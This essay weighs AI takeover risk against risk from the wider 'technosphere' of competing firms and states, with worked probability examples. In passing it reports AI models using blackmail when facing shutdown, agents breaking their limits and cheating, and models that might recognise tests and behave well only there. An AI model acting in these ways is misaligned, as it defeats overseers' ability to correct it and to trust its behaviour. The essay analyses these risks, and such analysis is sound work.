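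The novelist Charles Stross also called corporations "slow AI" in a talk that winter, and used their history to predict how computer-based AI would develop, according to a reader's comment on Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Schmachtenberger and others describe the whole market system as a misaligned superintelligence that turns forests, attention and creativity into money, with millions of firms and workers searching at once for new ways to earn. Supporters of this view concede that the market has also greatly raised living standards.

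Chiang claims less than this. He says corporations don't operate autonomously, and he doesn't call them superintelligent. His complaint about companies is reasonable, as the long history of leaded petrol shows. But he also concludes that fears of superintelligent AI probably reflect the habits of technology executives rather than a real threat. Alexander, who had argued in 2015 that organisations are not superintelligences, replied that a likeness between two things is no evidence against either. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't show that nobody will build a fusion power plant.

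Chiang also finds it odd that an AI could be clever enough to conquer the world but unable to question its goal. Alexander answers that understanding a value is different from acting on it. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy meeting their friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. Chiang's own example supports Alexander, since companies run by insightful people still do harm.

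### What corporations can't do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the fullest reply to the comparison. A corporation outperforms any individual at work that people can divide up, so Boeing's engineers can design a far better airliner than one of them could alone. But a company that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than enter its strongest player. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes the same point with three categories from Bostrom. A superintelligence might think faster than people, think better, or combine many minds to greater effect, and corporations come close only to the last.

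Collecting ideas from more people brings diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best idea from ten people will average about 115, the best from 100 people about 125 and the best from 1,000 about 132. Somebody also has to recognise the best idea, as Robert Miles points out in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.)

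Corporations are slow, too. Miles distinguishes how much work a system gets through from how quickly it reacts. A thousand clerks can add up a long list of numbers faster than one can, but a company can't answer a letter faster than someone can read it. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control corporations. An AI system might both get through more work and react faster than any group of people.

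A corporation also depends on people who can refuse. Suppose a harmful plan needs 100 employees, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and all make the same decision, that chance rises to 95%.

Real employees are less independent than this, because they follow one another and worry about their jobs. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests before American regulators exposed it in 2015. Copies of a model may also behave differently, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can keep people out of a building. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that fences work on people because a person, unlike a computer program, can't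 be separated from a body.

Corporations have pursued profit for centuries without ruining humanity, but this is weak evidence that AI systems with imperfect goals won't ruin it, because governments are stronger than modern companies and might be unable to restrain AI systems. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that governments are part of the reason corporations haven't done so. They would not let a large company keep nuclear weapons, for example. The British East India Company, which faced fewer restraints, had an army of about 200,000 men in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India. The British government took over its territories only in 1858, after a large rebellion.

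These replies are right about corporations staffed by people. Miles sets aside companies that use AI to keep the comparison simple, but those companies matter most here. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents could react in seconds, expand by copying software and face far fewer refusals to follow orders. Each job it automated would make Chiang's comparison more accurate. Competition gives companies a reason to automate, even though doing so removes some of what made them controllable.

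### The two views point by point

| Question | The runaway technosphere | Particular AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What is dangerous? | The worldwide network of people, machines and institutions | One system or a few |
| Does it have goals? | It needs none | Yes, in the sense that it plans and adapts to get a result |
| How fast does harm come? | Mostly over decades or longer, though a war could be quick | Possibly within days, after years of good behaviour |
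| What warning would there be? | Long and public, but people may not act on it | Failed tests and smaller incidents, unless the system hides its faults |
| Who could act? | Many governments and companies together | First the developer, then the governments that regulate it |

Gradual disempowerment falls between the two columns, since it would come from AI but slowly.

A short warning can be as useful as a long one if people can respond quickly. Governments have had more than thirty years to act on carbon dioxide, but emissions have kept rising. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could begin halting its own tests soon after an alert. But a developer's ability to act quickly would not help if an AI system took control before anyone noticed.

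Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise researchers who look for a single hazard, such as an asteroid or an AI system, that could kill everyone. Disaster specialists also study vulnerability, exposure and response. If an AI system attacks a country's water supply, the attack is the hazard, pumps that nobody can work by hand are a vulnerability, and the number of towns relying on them is the exposure. The response can also do harm, for instance if the government uses the attack to justify permanent emergency powers.

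People worried about AI takeover concentrate on the hazard, while much of the case against the technosphere concerns vulnerability and exposure. Reducing vulnerability helps even when nobody knows which hazard is coming. If there is a 10% chance of a serious attack on the pumps and half of such attacks would succeed, the risk of a successful attack is 5%. If engineers fit manual controls that cut the success rate to one in ten, the risk falls to 1%. The pumps would also be more likely to keep working after a solar storm.

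General repairs protect people less against an opponent that can plan than against a storm. Suppose a country has ten weak points, any one of which could bring down its water supply, and engineers repair nine of them. A storm that hits one of the ten at random is now only a tenth as likely to cause a failure, but an attacker who searches for the last weak point can still find it. Human attackers already search this way. If AI systems can do it much faster and without human direction, they are a new kind of hazard.

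Cremer and Kemp also object to what they call an exogenous threat model, in which dangerous technologies seem to arrive from outside society through progress that nobody can stop. Researchers who think this way ask which technology people should develop first, but rarely ask who wants it or whether to build it at all. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification as evidence that governments can give up a technology. Weather weapons were fairly easy to give up, because nobody had shown that they worked well.

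Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also look for the danger inside society. They call AGI an "endogenous" shock, meaning one that a system produces itself, as a stock market produces a bubble. An asteroid would be an external shock. Whether a shock is internal or external can affect how much warning people get. In a 2004 study of book sales, Sornette and three colleagues found that outside publicity made sales jump suddenly, whereas word of mouth raised them gradually. But internal causes don't guarantee a gradual rise in danger. An AI system that a company developed over several years could still act against people without warning.

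Sornette and colleagues discuss experiments in which AI models facing shutdown used blackmail. They think the models learned this from the human record, where blackmail differs only in degree from ultimatums and unfair contracts. On their account, AI is dangerous mainly because it amplifies what people already do and removes delays that used to limit the damage. For example, if a regulator needs 30 days to stop a harmful practice, a company that does it once a day will do it 30 times before it is stopped, while an AI system that does it 1,000 times a day will do it 30,000 times.

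This is a good explanation of why old safeguards might fail, but it doesn't rule out a takeover. An agent that threatens people to avoid being switched off is dangerous wherever it learned to do so. Human writing can't be the only source of such behaviour, since OpenAI found that its own training had reinforced its agents' attempts to cheat.

### Four cases

Competition and AI are advancing together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the danger. Four imagined worlds separate them.

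| World | If the technosphere is the main danger | If misaligned AI is the main danger | What people would still need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, unchecked competition | The danger remains and may grow | Most of the danger has gone | Limit competition |
| Misaligned AI, strong coordination | Much of the danger has gone | The danger remains | Fix the AI or keep it out of use |
| No advanced AI, continued growth | The danger remains | The danger is absent | Control weapons and cut pollution |
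| Aligned AI, strong coordination | The danger is low | The danger is low | Keep checks on whoever is in charge |

In a multipolar trap like that of the two coal countries, an AI adviser that faithfully served either government would recommend expanding, and both countries would end up worse off. Aligning each adviser with its owner does not resolve the conflict between the owners. But if the governments wanted a treaty, aligned AI might make coordination easier by helping them draft it and detect cheating.

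AI could be misaligned even if governments coordinated well. Suppose they ended the race and a single international laboratory built all the most advanced models. That laboratory could still reward the wrong behaviour during training. Capitalism is therefore not the whole problem, although University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports Chiang's later view that most fears about technology are really about how capitalism will use it.

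Coordination would still give the laboratory more time to find its mistakes. If each round of testing has an even chance of finding a fault, a hurried company that runs two rounds will miss it 25% of the time, while a laboratory that runs five will miss it 3% of the time. This advantage disappears if the model can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them. If every country used the same model, they would also all share any undetected fault.

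In the late twentieth century, the technosphere kept growing without advanced AI. The world had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and rising carbon emissions, but no AI system that could seize power. Giving up advanced AI would leave the problems of nuclear weapons and carbon emissions in place, and people would lose any help that AI could offer with them.

Stopping growth, however, would not necessarily stop AI. Dave Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania" and blames a culture that pursues growth for its own sake. That culture helps explain why investors pay for AI. But even spending 500 billion dollars a year on AI would take less than half of 1% of world output, so an economy that had stopped growing could still afford to develop it. Rollo sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which passed a resolution calling for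 a moratorium on AGI. A worldwide moratorium would deal with AI much more directly than a limit on growth.

Both views favour a world with aligned AI and strong coordination, but that world would still have dangers. Somebody would have to decide whose interests the AI systems served, and a world authority could become harmful, as Bostrom warned about singletons. Cremer and Kemp call harm from attempts to reduce danger "response risk". In their example, the United States responded to the threat of nuclear war with more secrecy and let the president alone order a launch. They think this made the country less democratic and not necessarily safer.

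Future evidence could show which view explains more. If laboratories under no commercial or military pressure kept producing AI systems that broke their limits, competition could not be the main cause. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted and people still lost their influence, correcting individual systems would not be enough. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 don't settle the question, because its agents broke their limits while the company was competing with other developers.

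### When alignment work speeds up the danger

The researcher Michael Nielsen worries most about aligned AI under unchecked competition. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. He thinks the main danger is the power ASI would give, whether people or machines use it. If a cheap and easily made technology could kill most of humanity, ASI might help someone find it much sooner. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". It is more extreme than Bostrom's black ball, which could be expensive and difficult to make.

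Nielsen argues that work on alignment can bring this danger closer:

1. Alignment makes AI models more useful to customers and more acceptable to governments.
2. Better products attract money, which pays for more powerful models.
3. Armies, criminals and others adapt the same techniques to their own purposes or remove the safeguards.
4. Dangerous abilities spread faster than institutions can learn to control them.

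Nielsen's main evidence for the first two steps is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing it in the 2010s as an alignment technique. It made ChatGPT much more polite, which helped the chatbot spread very quickly and set off a race for investment. For the third step, Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic viruses.

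Events in 2026 also support the first step. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not know how to keep the model within its limits.

Whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on how much it changes the risks of takeover and misuse. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance that people use AI to cause a global catastrophe. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Now suppose alignment work halves the chance of a takeover to 5% but speeds up AI, which makes misuse more likely. The chance of avoiding both rises only if the risk of misuse stays below 10%, since 0.95 × 0.90 is also 85.5%.

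Nielsen recommends working on governance, defences and ways to slow AI down, since companies will pay for alignment anyway. But if companies would hire someone else to do the same work, one more alignment researcher neither speeds up AI much nor makes it much safer, which weakens his warning. Some safety work also slows companies down. For example, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses that OpenAI then had to repair.

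Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is that if one superintelligent system is going to dominate the world, its alignment matters more than anything else. Nielsen accepts that alignment would be necessary in that case, but still expects the market to supply plenty of it.

He is more convincing when he says that a system's safety depends on its surroundings. Anyone can start a fire with a match, and people manage that risk with fire brigades, alarms and building rules rather than by making matches safe. An estimate he cites put American spending on fire protection at 273 billion dollars in 2014, about five times the losses from fire. Most of that money goes to reducing what Cremer and Kemp call vulnerability. Protection against engineered viruses might need a similar effort, however well AI developers aligned their models.

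### Counting a risk twice

Estimating the risk from AI and the risk from the technosphere separately, then adding them, can count the same catastrophe twice. Suppose AI has a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe if developers take their time and a 10% chance if they race. Suppose they do race, and there is also a 3% chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war between rival states.

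| What is being counted | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Risk that involves AI | 10 |
| Risk that involves competition | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| The two added together | 19 |
| Actual total | 13 at most |

The AI figure already includes the 6 points that racing adds. The total is therefore the 10 points that involve AI plus the 3 that don't, or slightly less if both catastrophes could happen. The benefits of remedies overlap in the same way. Ending the race would remove 6 points of AI risk and perfect alignment would remove all 10, so doing both would remove 10 points rather than 16.

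Doctors know this problem from asbestos and smoking. In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published yearly lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men. The rate was about 11 for men with neither exposure, 58 for asbestos workers who didn't smoke, 123 for smokers who didn't work with asbestos and 602 for asbestos workers who smoked. Without smoking, the last group would have had 544 fewer deaths (602 − 58), and without asbestos it would have had 479 fewer (602 − 123). These add up to 1,023, more than the 602 who died, because many of the deaths needed both causes and are counted twice.

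Studying each hazard alone can also lead researchers to underestimate the total risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that hazards interact with each other and with weaknesses in society. If a food shortage raised the chance of nuclear war from 1% to 3%, an estimate based on normal times would be 2 percentage points too low.

One way to avoid both mistakes is to estimate the risk in each possible situation and weight it by how likely that situation is. If the risk from AI is 10% when the race continues and 4% when it doesn't, an 80% chance that it continues gives an overall risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4%, or 8.8%. A treaty that cut that chance to 30% would lower the risk to 5.8%. The reduction is 3 percentage points whether the treaty is described as making AI safer or as restraining the technosphere.
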